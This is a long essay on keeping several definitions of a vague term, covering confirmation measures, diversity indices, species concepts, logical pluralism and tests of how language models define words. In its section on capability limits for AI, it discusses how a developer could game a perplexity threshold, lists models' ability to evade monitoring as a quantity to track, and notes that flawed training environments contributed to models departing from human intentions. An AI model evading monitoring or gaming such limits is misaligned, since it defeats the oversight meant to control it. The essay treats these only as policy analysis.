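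An incomplete ranking can still guide a choice. Sen calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative, and maximal if no alternative is better. If diversity is the only consideration, A and B are both maximal but neither is optimal. The unanimity ordering gives a conservation charity that can protect only one of the three a reason to reject C, but no reason to prefer either A or B over the other. Sen compares people who insist on an optimal choice to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved because it could not decide which of two haystacks was better, even though either was better than starving.

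Sen also distinguishes tentative incompleteness, which further information or thought might remove, from assertive incompleteness, which remains after the reasoning is finished. If the shares in the table come from a small sample, counting more animals may reduce the uncertainty about whether A or B is more diverse, but it will not settle the question if the shares are exact.

### Measures of confirmation

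Philosophers who agree that evidence confirms a hypothesis when it makes the hypothesis more probable still disagree about how to measure the amount. Three popular measures compare the probability of H before and after someone learns E:

- Difference: P(H | E) − P(H).
- Ratio: P(H | E) / P(H).
- Odds ratio: the odds of H given E, divided by the odds of H beforehand, where a probability of p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p).

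The odds ratio equals P(E | H) / P(E | not-H), so many authors call it the likelihood ratio. Some take logarithms of the ratio and the odds ratio, which doesn't change either measure's rankings.

| Rise in probability | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.09 | 10 | 11 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.30 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.09 | 1.1 | 11 |

The three measures agree about whether E confirms H. They also agree about which of two pieces of evidence confirms the same hypothesis more, because all three increase with the final probability if the initial one is fixed. They can disagree when the hypotheses start with different probabilities. The rise from 0.5 to 0.8 is the largest of the three on the difference measure and the smallest on the odds ratio. The unanimity ordering ranks only one pair of rises in the table. It places the rise from 0.01 to 0.10 at least as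 high as the rise from 0.9 to 0.99, because the first is larger on the ratio measure and the two tie on the others.

Fitelson (1999) showed in *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation* that many published arguments about confirmation implicitly depend on the choice of measure. The seven well-known arguments he examined include John Earman's treatment of irrelevant additions to a hypothesis and Paul Horwich's treatment of Hempel's ravens.

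Dice illustrate Earman's argument. Someone rolls a red die and a blue die and learns that the red one shows an even number. This raises the probability of "red six" from 1/6 to 1/3 and that of "red six and blue six" from 1/36 to 1/18. So the evidence confirms a hypothesis that is partly about the blue die, even though the red die's result has no bearing on the blue one. Earman thought this was tolerable as long as the longer hypothesis receives less confirmation. It does on the difference measure (0.03 against 0.17) and on the odds ratio (2.06 against 2.5). But the ratio measure gives 2 for both, because the ratio is 1/P(E) whenever a hypothesis implies the evidence, whatever else the hypothesis contains. Earman's argument therefore fails on that measure.

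Horwich wanted to explain why a white shoe does not seem to confirm that all ravens are black. That hypothesis is logically equivalent to "All non-black things are non-ravens", which the shoe does seem to confirm. The usual Bayesian reply is that the shoe confirms the hypothesis, but by much less than a black raven does. This reply requires a measure on which evidence confirms a hypothesis more if it leaves the hypothesis more probable. All three measures in the table meet this condition, but one of Carnap's measures, P(H and E) − P(H)P(E), does not. It equals the difference measure multiplied by P(E). A randomly chosen object is much more likely to be a non-black non-raven than a black raven, so on Carnap's measure the shoe can confirm the hypothesis more than the black raven does.

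In 1999 there still seemed to be a way to save every argument Fitelson had examined, by adopting the difference measure. Brössel, in *The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux*, closed off that option for a different set of four arguments, which include Earman's and Horwich's. He drew six requirements from them, tested nine measures, and found that none met all six. No future measure can do so either, because two of the requirements contradict each other:

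- Logicality: evidence that implies a hypothesis confirms it to the maximum degree.
- Continuity: if the evidence makes two hypotheses almost equally probable, it gives more confirmation to the one that is more informative by a clear margin.

Suppose someone learns that a die shows six, so that "six" and "even" are both now certain. Logicality implies that the two hypotheses have received the same degree of confirmation, while Continuity implies that "six" has received more, because it excludes more possibilities. The odds ratio satisfies Logicality, since it is infinite for both hypotheses. The difference measure satisfies Continuity, since it gives 5/6 for "six" and 1/2 for "even".

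Monists can reply that one measure is right, so an argument that fails only on the wrong measures is not flawed. According to Brössel, most Bayesian epistemologists lean towards monism. *Symmetries and Asymmetries in Evidential Support* (Eells and Fitelson 2002) used symmetry to challenge many of the proposed measures. One can argue this way against the ratio measure, because its value stays the same when the evidence and the hypothesis are swapped. Learning that a die shows six proves that it shows an even number, but learning that it shows an even number only modestly supports six. The ratio is 2 in both directions. Fitelson eventually came to favour the likelihood ratio, and Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004) cite his "strong grounds" for it.

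The symmetry argument is a good reason to leave the ratio out of a family meant to measure how strongly evidence supports a conclusion. Earman's argument then holds on both remaining measures in the table. But the rise from 0.5 to 0.8 is still the largest on one of them and the smallest on the other. A monist also has to decide between Logicality and Continuity. Brössel asks monists to say which argument they would give up, and to explain why a measure on which that argument fails is still adequate.

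James M. Joyce, a pluralist, holds that the various measures capture different but legitimate concepts of evidence. Brössel finds this attractive, but he thinks pluralists must show that a theory of confirmation needs at least two measures, and must provide criteria for excluding the rest. Pluralists can say that each of the four arguments succeeds on some measure, but they cannot combine the conclusions as if a single measure supported them all.

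Monists and pluralists can both use the unanimity ordering in the meantime. They can agree on which comparisons it contains, even though monists will regard its gaps as tentative and pluralists will regard some of them as permanent.

### When unanimity misleads

Adding a measure to a family can remove comparisons from the unanimity ordering but can never add any, so a large family may settle very little. Vincenzo Crupi, Katya Tentori and Michel Gonzalez proposed a measure that, for rises in probability, divides the difference by the largest possible rise, 1 − P(H). It gives about 0.09, 0.60 and 0.90 for the three rises in the table. Adding it to the other three measures removes the one surviving comparison. A family has this problem when it leaves unranked a high share of the pairs that people need to compare. That share varies by subject. Jenkins (2020), in *Inequality comparisons with ordinal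 data*, found a substantial number of unanimous rankings when comparing inequality of life satisfaction in six countries.

A family can also be so small that its members agree only because it omits one that would disagree. *BeDivFuzz* (2022), a paper on software testing that borrows the Hill numbers from ecology, reports that people typically use q = 0, 1 and 2. If one species in a community has half of the individuals and ten others have 5% each, the community scores 11, 6.32 and 3.64 at those values, higher than B's score each time. At q = 3, however, it scores only 2.81, while B still scores 3.

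It is therefore worth testing the extreme candidates before concluding that they all agree. *Approximating unanimity orderings* used income data for 80 countries to test how well a few inequality measures approximate the full Lorenz ranking. Three or four measures predicted it with 99% accuracy, provided two of them focused on the extreme top and bottom of the distribution. The measures economists normally use could miss most cases in which Lorenz curves cross.

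Testing extremes doesn't help if all the members share a mistaken assumption. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) points out that Hill numbers ignore how similar species are. Suppose that the three species in B are almost identical, with a similarity of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two in C have nothing in common. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (2015) describes a version of the measures that accounts for similarity. At q = 2, the score is 1 divided by the average similarity of two randomly chosen individuals. Two individuals from B belong to the same species a third of the time, so their average similarity is 1/3 + (2/3 × 0.9), or 0.93, and B scores 1.07. C still scores 1.47. B scores 1.07 at every q and C never scores below 1.25, so C now ranks as more diverse at every q, although B did under the original measures. People couldn't have detected this error from the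 original ordering. They have to identify what all the members assume and then try a measure that doesn't assume it.

Including one bad concept among the candidates can destroy agreement that people were right to rely on. Economists have often measured inequality by the standard deviation of the logarithms of incomes. Sen notes that this figure can fall when a poorer person gives money to a richer one, if both have relatively high incomes. Suppose eight people have an income of 1, one has 10 and one has 20. If the person with 10 gives 5 to the person with 20, the standard deviation of the logarithms falls from 1.07 to 1.03, as though incomes had become more equal. If this measure were among the candidates, they would not all agree that the gift increased inequality.

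One can check whether a single measure blocks many comparisons by removing the measures one at a time and seeing whether many comparisons return. But a measure that disagrees with all the others may still be the only good one, so excluding it requires an independent reason. The perverse response to transfers is such a reason. Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez's measure also removed an agreement, but that alone is not a reason to exclude it.

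Finally, an "or" statement can be true on every member even though neither of its parts is true on all of them, as with the blob that is pink or red. "A or B is the most diverse of the three communities" is true at every q, but "A is the most diverse" is false at high values of q and "B is the most diverse" is false at low ones. Someone who hears only the "or" statement may think that a more thorough survey would reveal which of the two is really the most diverse, so the report should give the values of q at which each part is true. If a charity's rules require it to fund the most diverse community, the "or" statement rules out C, but the charity cannot name a recipient until someone chooses a value of q.

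## Deciding when to settle on one definition or drop the word

Ecologists who publish diversity scores can keep using several values of q indefinitely, while the charity has to name a recipient. Much of the difference comes from how much the people in each case depend on one another.

A simple model makes this clearer. Suppose that k users of a word each prefer a different definition. If they all keep their own, every pair who exchange results pay a cost c to convert them. If they all adopt one user's definition, the other k − 1 users each lose an amount d, because it suits their work less well. When everyone exchanges results with everyone else there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the common definition is cheaper if

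c · k(k − 1)/2 > d(k − 1), that is, if k > 2d/c.

If an unsuitable definition burdens a user five times as much as a conversion, a common definition reduces the total burden once there are more than ten users. But if each user exchanges results with only two others, there are just k pairs, and separate definitions remain less burdensome however large the group becomes. Few people could estimate c and d for a real term. The model also omits cases where nobody can convert the results and cases where a group must reach a single verdict, which conversion cannot supply.

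### Species concepts and shared records

Biologists have proposed more than twenty definitions of "species". Three of the main ones are:

- The biological concept, which Ernst Mayr made standard in the 1940s. A species is a group of populations that interbreed in nature, or could, and that are reproductively isolated from other such groups.
- The phylogenetic concept, here in Joel Cracraft's version from 1983. A species is the smallest group of organisms with a shared ancestry that biologists can tell apart from other such groups.
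- The ecological concept, which Leigh Van Valen proposed in 1976. A species is a lineage that occupies its own niche.

Each concept handles some cases badly. Bdelloid rotifers are tiny aquatic animals, and nobody has ever found a male, so a definition based on interbreeding is no use for classifying them. Some oaks hybridise freely yet remain ecologically distinct, which was one of Van Valen's reasons for preferring a definition based on niches. The phylogenetic concept applies to both bdelloids and oaks, but under it every isolated bird population with slightly different plumage may count as a species.

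The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1984 that biologists need several species concepts because they ask different kinds of questions. Some explain organisms' features by shared internal structure and others by shared history, and these explanations can require different groupings. Marc Ereshefsky agreed in 1992 that there are several good concepts but thought Kitcher had accepted too many. He held that species must be lineages, and that interbreeding, ecological selection and common descent produce different kinds of lineages, which often overlap only partly. Since these lineages have no other common feature that makes them all species, he proposed dropping the word "species" in favour of "biospecies", "ecospecies" and "phylospecies".

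Kevin de Queiroz gives the best-known monist account of species. He argues that nearly all biologists already agree that species are separately evolving lineages. Lineages acquire reproductive isolation, visible differences and separate niches as they diverge, in no fixed order, so biologists should treat these properties as evidence of separation rather than as rival definitions. This explains why the different species concepts agree so often about lineages that separated long ago. It is less helpful for compiling a list of species, because most disputed populations have acquired some of the properties but not others, and the compiler still has to decide whether they count as species.

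That decision can change how many species biologists count. In 2004, Paul-Michael Agapow and colleagues collected published cases in which biologists had classified the same group of organisms under both a phylogenetic species concept and another concept. The phylogenetic classifications recognised about 48% more species. Since the number of organisms was the same, the average population per species would fall by about a third. The 48% figure may not hold for all organisms, because biologists probably reclassify a group more often when they already suspect that it contains unrecognised species.

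Splitting a species can change its conservation status without any change in the wild. The International Union for Conservation of Nature classes a species as vulnerable if it has fewer than 1,000 mature individuals. Suppose a bird species has 1,500 mature individuals, divided equally among three islands. It does not qualify as vulnerable by that rule. If a taxonomist finds a consistent difference in plumage between the islands and splits the species into three, each new species has 500 mature individuals and qualifies.

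In 2017 Stephen Garnett and Les Christidis complained in *Nature* that anarchy in taxonomy was harming conservation. Taxonomists were free to split or merge species by whatever concept they liked, while laws and treaties treated the results as fixed. Garnett and Christidis wanted the International Union of Biological Sciences to take charge of the process. Scott Thomson and well over a hundred other researchers replied in 2018 that a classification is a scientific hypothesis that colleagues should test, and that giving a governing body power over it would suppress research. They thought conservation law should adapt to changes in taxonomy.

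Both complaints have merit, and they are compatible if a list is separate from the research behind it. By 2020 Garnett, Christidis and Thomson had co-authored principles for a single list of the world's species. The list would be formally governed, but it would be based on science, and taxonomists would be free to disagree with it. Legislators also have some freedom in how they define "species". The United States' Endangered Species Act includes subspecies and, for vertebrates, distinct population segments. Officials can therefore protect one island's birds without deciding whether they are a species, which removes some of the pressure on taxonomists.

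Birds are the most advanced test of such a list. In 2020, Christopher McClure and colleagues compared how the four world checklists then in use treated raptors. Of 665 species that appeared on at least one list, only 453 were the same on all four. The shortest list had 528 raptors and the longest 580. A working group of the International Ornithologists' Union then reviewed the disagreements case by case and in June 2025 published AviList, a unified checklist with 11,131 species.

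AviList settled which birds to list as species, but not what "species" means. Ornithologists can use it to record sightings and still argue that a phylogenetic concept is better for studying evolution. In 2016, George Barrowclough and colleagues estimated that under such a concept there would be about 18,000 bird species, and a committee's decision to list 11,131 does not refute that estimate. The compilers also expect to revise the list, which would make little sense if they had permanently fixed the meaning of "species".

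The checklist also includes nearly 20,000 subspecies, which makes it easier to reverse a decision. Two counts can be merged by adding them, but splitting an old count requires further information. After American ornithologists divided the western scrub-jay into two species in 2016, a record that gave only the old name no longer identified the species. The location usually shows which one it was, because the two live mostly in different places, but they meet in western Nevada. People who must share a classification should therefore record finer units than it requires, so that later users can regroup them.

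### Logics and the problem of what to believe

Some decisions force a choice even on someone working alone. The clearest example comes from logic, where the vague term is "follows from". Carnap held that everyone is free to build their own logical language, a position that Pearson (2017), in *Carnap, Explication, and Social History*, calls his Principle of Tolerance. The pluralism that Jc Beall and Greg Restall defended in their 2006 book *Logical Pluralism* is bolder, because they think that several relations of logical consequence hold between the sentences of one language. They start from a schema:

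An argument is validₓ if and only if its conclusion is true in every caseₓ in which all its premises are true.

The schema does not define anything until someone specifies what a case is. Beall and Restall think there are several good ways to do this, as long as the resulting relation is necessary and formal and bears on how people ought to reason.

| What counts as a case | Resulting logic | An inference it rejects |
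|---|---|---|
| A complete and consistent way for things to be | Classical | None of those below |
| A stage in the construction of proofs | Intuitionistic | From "not not-A" to A |
| A situation, which may be incomplete or inconsistent | Relevant | From "A or B" and "not A" to B |

A small example shows why the intuitionistic logician rejects the inference in the table. "Not A" is true at a stage if neither that stage nor any later one establishes A. Suppose there are two stages, and only the second establishes A. Then "not A" is true at neither stage, so "not not-A" is true at the first stage even though A is not yet true there.

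Critics including Graham Priest and Stephen Read object that this pluralism collapses into monism once someone has to decide what to believe. Suppose a woman knows her key is in the drawer or in her coat, and then finds that it is not in the drawer. In classical logic, it follows that the key is in the coat. In relevant logic it doesn't, because there are inconsistent situations in which the key both is and is not in the drawer, and in some of those it isn't in the coat. She knows the premises are true, so if the actual world is one of the classical cases, the conclusion is true too. Relevant logic gives her no reason to doubt it, so she should believe the classical conclusion and look in the coat.

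The argument applies to any two logics that preserve truth in the actual world. A chain of steps that uses one logic at some points and the other at others also preserves truth, so anyone who wants only to believe truths can combine the two into a single, stronger logic. The pluralist can't avoid this result by accepting only arguments that are valid in every logic on the list, because that also means following one logic, though a weaker one.

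Beall and Restall can answer that people want more from an argument than truth. Consider a proof that there are irrational numbers a and b for which aᵇ is rational. If √2 to the power √2 is rational, then a = b = √2 works. If it is irrational, then it can serve as a, with b = √2, because aᵇ is then 2. The proof is classically valid, but it does not show which pair works, and an intuitionist rejects it because it assumes that one of the two alternatives must hold. Another proof gives a specific pair, a = √2 and b = log₂ 9, for which aᵇ = 3. A programmer who needs the actual numbers has good reason to care about the difference.

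Colin Caret replies that the standards for "valid" shift with the context, as standards for "tall" do. Each context has a single logic to follow, but which logic that is depends on the context. Gillian Russell and Christopher Blake-Turner instead reject the assumption that logic by itself determines what people should believe. If validity is only a matter of which sentences are true in which cases, several kinds of validity can coexist, and what people should believe also depends on a separate principle, such as a preference for truth.

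Each reply saves pluralism by giving something up. On Caret's view, nobody ever follows two logics at once, and critics can ask what happens when someone carries a conclusion from one context into another. Russell and Blake-Turner abandon the requirement that validity guide reasoning, which Beall and Restall had built into their account. The example of the irrational numbers holds up best, though it supports a modest pluralism in which different logics are used to answer different questions. The collapse objection seems correct about whether to believe a conclusion when the premises are known to be true. It does not apply to the programmer's question, or to that of a clerk whose files contradict each other. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, and the clerk cannot rely on the premises being true because at least one of them is false.

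The objection also depends on one option allowing everything the others allow, which is not true of most families of definitions. Classical logic is preferable because it supports every belief that the weaker logics support, along with further true ones. Criteria of fairness, however, can require opposite decisions about the same defendant, so nobody can satisfy them all by adopting the strongest. Anyone who has to act must still choose a criterion, but the need to act is not a reason to choose one over another.

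### A limit on AI capability

A group faces the same difficulty when a rule has a threshold. In late 2026 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI companies, publicly disagreed about how to measure a language model's capability in order to limit it.

Developers train such models in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and receives rewards for success. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts unseen text after the first stage. If it gives probability pᵢ to the i-th of n tokens (words or pieces of words), based on the tokens before it, then

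perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gives every token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers often report its logarithm, called the loss, which ranks models in the same order.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed the measure, perplexity, on 22 November and published his company's own figures. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most methods in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor of text, so developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits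 on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and wanted developers to show they have enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They did not say where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve in return and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for instance in forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he found three drawbacks to using it as the basis for a limit.

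The first is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A Chinese news report on the reply, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, makes the same point with GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but scored 22 points apart.

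The second drawback Kaplan raises is that a company could evade the limit, giving up almost nothing, by changing its training so that the loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable. The third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, where he thinks the risk of models departing from human intentions may be greater. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

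Before Kaplan replied, Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) had raised the problem of comparing companies that divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 200 on the same passage. If one divides it into 100 tokens, its average loss is 2 and its perplexity is 7.4. If the other divides it into 80 longer tokens, its average loss is 2.5 and its perplexity is 12.2, although both predicted the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this discrepancy, but not those caused by different test passages or training data. OpenAI's pretraining also improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, according to the same commentary. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss could have left most of the progress in those years unrestricted.

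These are strong reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, but Pachocki had not quite proposed that. As Kaplan describes the proposal, companies would adopt limits based on loss and other measurements. Kaplan would keep loss and also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who considers perplexity a natural metric for many such schemes. The two sides therefore disagree less than the headlines suggest, and the main open question is how to combine the measures.

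A rule needs one verdict for each case, and it can use several measures to reach that verdict, although people often say it needs one number. The rule could require a company to pause when any measure passes its limit, or only when all of them do. Requiring all would be a poor choice here, because a company could avoid pausing by manipulating a single measure. Under the "any" rule, a company that deliberately worsened its model's loss would still run into the limit on overall capability. The "any" rule would also cause more unnecessary pauses. For example, GPT-4.5 might have to wait because of its loss even though a more capable model had caused no trouble.

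A unanimity ordering would leave GPT-4.5 and o3 unranked, which is accurate but doesn't help whoever must decide whether training may continue. With either rule, someone must also choose a limit for each measure, so keeping four measures means negotiating four limits. That seems worth the trouble when the first measure is so easy to manipulate. Carnap did not require an explicatum to resist manipulation, presumably because nobody gains from having a whale classified as a piscis, but a definition used in a rule does need to resist it.

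### When people want the word itself

In the examples so far, people could give each definition its own subscript and lose only convenience, but in a dispute over marriage they would lose more. The philosopher A. W. Carus has suggested that citizens could settle political disagreements much as scientists refine their technical language, and Pearson examines what this would involve.

The citizens would first explain the problem to one another in their own terms. They would then negotiate exact definitions and principles for their debate, starting with easy matters such as speaking times and voting rules. They would argue about proposals only after that. In Pearson's example, the proposals might include marriage for opposite-sex couples and legally equivalent civil unions for same-sex couples; marriage for all couples; and, as Claudia Card recommends, civil unions for everyone and no state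 marriage at all. If the group negotiated a consensus, it would have explicated "marriage". If it reached a deadlock, it could go back and define more terms.

Suppose the citizens distinguish marriage₁, which is open only to opposite-sex couples, from marriage₂, which is open to all, and understand both definitions perfectly, but still disagree about which one the state should call marriage. California was in a similar situation in 2008. Same-sex couples could already register domestic partnerships with nearly all the legal rights of marriage, and the state's Supreme Court ruled that withholding the name from them was unconstitutional. It left open whether the state could give some other name to every couple's union. The couples had mainly lacked the public standing that comes with the word, and a new word with the same definition could not have supplied that standing at once.

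Chalmers's test is to bar the disputed word and see whether the parties still disagree. Without the word "marriage", they can still ask whether the state should give every couple the same publicly honoured status. They disagree about that, so the dispute is not merely verbal. But this case casts doubt on his view that, once people agree about everything else, the remaining question is how a community uses a word, because here the remaining question is how the state ought to use it, and the answer affects people's lives.

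Clearer definitions can still help. Margaret Somerville argues that restricting marriage to opposite-sex couples lets it symbolise the state's support for procreation. Pearson suggests that others could ask her what "symbolise" means and whether the symbolism is necessary or merely useful. Someone could be satisfied with both answers and still think the restriction unjust. Pearson concludes that not all citizens would accept the pragmatic principles behind Carnap's ideal. People who believe their understanding of marriage is correct, and that everyone ought to adopt it, have no reason to treat its definition as a proposal to be judged by its usefulness. He sees better prospects for explication in the social sciences, where historians could use exact concepts to describe past disputes, such as those about adoption in the early twentieth century.

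### Dropping the word or keeping it as an umbrella

Eliminativists would avoid some disputes by dropping the word. The most developed case for doing so is Edouard Machery's 2009 book *Doing without Concepts*, which argues that psychologists should stop using the word "concept". Experiments suggest that people store at least three kinds of information about a category such as dogs. A prototype describes what dogs are typically like, exemplars are memories of particular dogs, and a theory explains why dogs are as they are. Machery argues that the three have little in common beyond being about dogs. People acquire them differently and use them in different mental processes, so a finding about one is a poor guide to the others.

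If that is right, the shared word "concept" encourages psychologists to ask which theory of concepts is correct, and to treat evidence for prototypes as evidence against exemplars, when people may well have both. It also distracts them from the better question of when people use each kind and how the kinds interact. The names "prototype", "exemplar" and "theory" are already available, so psychologists would lose little by dropping "concept".

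Daniel Weiskopf accepts that there are several kinds of concept but thinks the general word "concept" is still useful. He argues that all three kinds help people to sort things and draw inferences, and that people can combine them in a single thought, so psychologists need a term for whatever plays that role. Ingo Brigandt similarly argues that biologists use the general word "species" to state what they are looking for before they know which definition a particular group of organisms will fit. By 2010 Ereshefsky had changed his advice. He still doubted that all species have anything distinctive in common, but he saw practical reasons for keeping the word and credited Darwin with a similar attitude.

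Engineers have long used "hardness" as a general term for several measures. They press a ball or a diamond into a material and report the result with the name of the scale, as in 200 HB (Brinell) or 200 HV (Vickers). Because they always name the scale, the general word causes no confusion, and it is a convenient title for a chapter or a laboratory.

Psychiatrists had better reasons to give up "hysteria". In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association removed it from its manual of diagnoses and divided the cases among several others, including conversion disorder and dissociative disorders. Keeping "hysteria" as an umbrella term for these diagnoses would still have suggested a common cause that nobody had established, and would have preserved the word's association with centuries of prejudice about women.

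Taylor and Vickers's view that the answer varies with the term fits these examples better than a general policy would. The decision should depend less on the number of successors than on whether people who hear the general word infer things that are true of only one successor. "Species" has more than twenty definitions and remains useful, while "hysteria" had only a handful of successors when psychiatrists dropped it.

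### Conditions for each choice

Several definitions are worth keeping if they give different results that matter to someone, if users can say which one they mean, and if nobody has to act on a single shared answer. The label also has to stay with the result when people report it. Engineers give the scale with a reading, but newspapers seldom name the species concept behind a count of endangered species.

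A group should choose one definition when it must produce a single record, rule or decision and inconsistent answers would do more harm than a somewhat unsuitable common one. The choice should apply only to that use, as AviList's does. The group should set a review date and keep data detailed enough for someone to undo the choice. If people will have a motive to manipulate the result, several measures and a fixed way of combining them are safer than a single measure. If the word confers standing or rights, a panel of experts can explain what each definition implies, but it has no special authority to decide who gets the word, so that decision requires a court, a legislature or a vote.

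Dropping the word makes sense when more precise terms can replace it wherever it was useful and the word keeps leading people to false conclusions. A research group can test whether it still needs the word by avoiding it for a while. If the group can state its findings and plan new work without it, it can probably drop the word permanently. But if members soon invent another general term to replace it, they needed a term that covers all the precise concepts.

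## What language models produce when asked to define vague terms

People have usually built families of definitions by hand, often over decades. A language model can draft a definition in seconds, and researchers have begun to test how good such drafts are. Most have tested single definitions, or tasks that only resemble defining a term. Stronger models have appeared since nearly all of these tests, so the results are a better guide to the kinds of mistakes models make than to how often the best current models make them.

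### Attacking and repairing one definition

Drucker and Mahowald chose 20 everyday concepts, ten nouns and ten verbs, for the Counterexample Game, in which each round consists of one counterexample and one repair. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a short starting definition of each concept, such as "a person you like who also likes you" for "friend". The instructions prohibited the model making a repair from switching to a different concept, making the definition trivial or merely listing exceptions.

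In the longer chains, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds. In the shorter ones, Claude Opus 4.5 did both jobs for ten rounds. Opus also rated the results of both kinds of chain. The table covers the longer chains.

| | At the start | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the definition | 11 words | 95 words |
| Conciseness, on a scale from 1 to 5 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
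| Counterexamples that Opus judged valid | 48% | 9% |

Rated accuracy rose a little in the first two rounds and then levelled off. The definitions increasingly resembled lists of special cases, despite the instructions.

The definitions' accuracy had stopped improving long before the fall in valid counterexamples, so the fall is not a sign that the definitions had become nearly right. Each round also required a counterexample, whether or not the definition still had a flaw. By the end, about ten out of eleven repairs were made in response to an objection that Opus considered mistaken. Someone using this method could probably stop after two rounds and lose very little.

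Stronger models may do better. Opus judged 69% of its own first-round counterexamples valid, compared with 48% of those from the mixed group, although it may have judged its own work leniently. By the second half of the ten-round chains, the share of its counterexamples it judged valid had dropped to between 17% and 30%. Showing the models every earlier counterexample and repair made almost no difference.

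All these rates depend on the judge, and Opus accepted nearly twice as many of the 60 sampled counterexamples as the human raters did. The five human raters, two authors and three philosophy graduate students, did not agree closely with one another either. Pairs of them scored between 0.10 and 0.38 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Opus scored 0.42 against the majority verdict.

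Most disagreements between Opus and the human raters were over counterexamples that Opus accepted and the rater rejected. The published counts imply that raters accepted only 47% of the counterexamples Opus accepted, but agreed with 90% of its rejections. Drucker and Mahowald suggest treating Opus's validity rates as upper limits on what people would accept, which is sensible for the early rounds. But if the same percentages held in round 50, people would accept about 13% of the counterexamples, more than the 9% Opus accepted, because they would also accept a tenth of the many that Opus rejected.

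Some of the disputed cases seem to depend on which sense of a word the rater had in mind. Opus accepted children's make-believe with no fixed rules as a counterexample to a definition of "game", while four of the five people said that such play is not a game. In another case, a mother tells her child, "You left the milk out again," and "accuse" is defined as saying that someone did something wrong. One rater pointed out that this definition could require the speaker to say that the act was wrong, or only to report an act that was in fact wrong. If leaving the milk out is wrong, the mother accuses her child on the second reading, but perhaps not on the first.

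A very different test also suggests that models find fault with definitions too readily. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) took correct definitions from an international standard with 5,381 entries and created false versions of them. All five models tested (GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were much better at spotting the false definitions than at accepting the correct ones. The standard often gives several definitions of one term, so a model that treats only one as correct might reject the others. Whatever the cause, a repair loop that uses such a model as its critic will rarely reach a definition the critic accepts.

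### Whether "expert" was hiding two senses

To see how the content of the definitions changed, Drucker and Mahowald had Claude 3.5 Sonnet identify 12 to 16 possible conditions for each concept and mark which ones each definition in a chain required. Some conditions were stable, such as giving up resentment, which nearly every definition of "forgive" required. But in the chains for "expert", the requirement that an expert understand the principles of a field, rather than just have knowledge of it, appeared and disappeared about four times in ten rounds.

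A revision loop could go back and forth because it forces two senses of a word, such as "expert", into one definition. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge stands, while a lifelong mushroom picker may identify poisonous species without fail but be unable to explain how. A definition that requires an understanding of principles excludes the mushroom picker, so someone offers the picker as a counterexample and the reviser drops the requirement. The new definition may then admit a person who has memorised a handbook, so the next reviser puts the requirement back. With two definitions, expert₁ and expert₂, the reviser could keep the requirement in one and leave it out of the other.

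The evidence for this reading is weak. If each reviser had tossed a coin to decide whether to include the condition, it would have changed about five times in ten rounds, so four changes could easily be noise. Opus also judged only 23% of the counterexamples to definitions of "expert" valid, one of the lowest rates among the 20 concepts. If the definition had alternated between two real senses, one would expect more valid counterexamples. "Forgive" had a rate of 52%, yet kept its central condition. The marking may also have added noise, since Claude had to decide whether a definition implicitly required a condition.

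Drucker and Mahowald offer other explanations for the differences between concepts. Some concepts may be harder to define. A definition may change so much in one round that an earlier objection no longer applies. And philosophers have written so much about lying, consent and knowledge that a model may be able to reproduce a fairly good definition from its training data. A more direct test would give the models two definitions of "expert" to maintain and see whether the condition became a stable part of one and stayed out of the other. The same test on "forgive" would show whether any concept becomes more stable with two definitions.

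### Sorting uses and defining a given sense

Haket and Daniels (2024), in *BERT's Conceptual Cartography*, used an early language model to notice a word's different senses, which has to happen before anyone can define them. BERT converts each occurrence of a word into a list of numbers that reflects the surrounding text, so occurrences in similar contexts get similar numbers, but it doesn't write definitions. They applied it to 24 words in recordings of everyday British conversation. "Duty" had the most varied uses, which formed five overlapping clusters, and they conclude that a single idealised meaning would represent these uses poorly.

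Such a map can help an explicator avoid defining a term too soon, but clusters of contexts are not the same as senses. "Planet" had four clusters, yet people may well mean the same thing by it in all four kinds of conversation.

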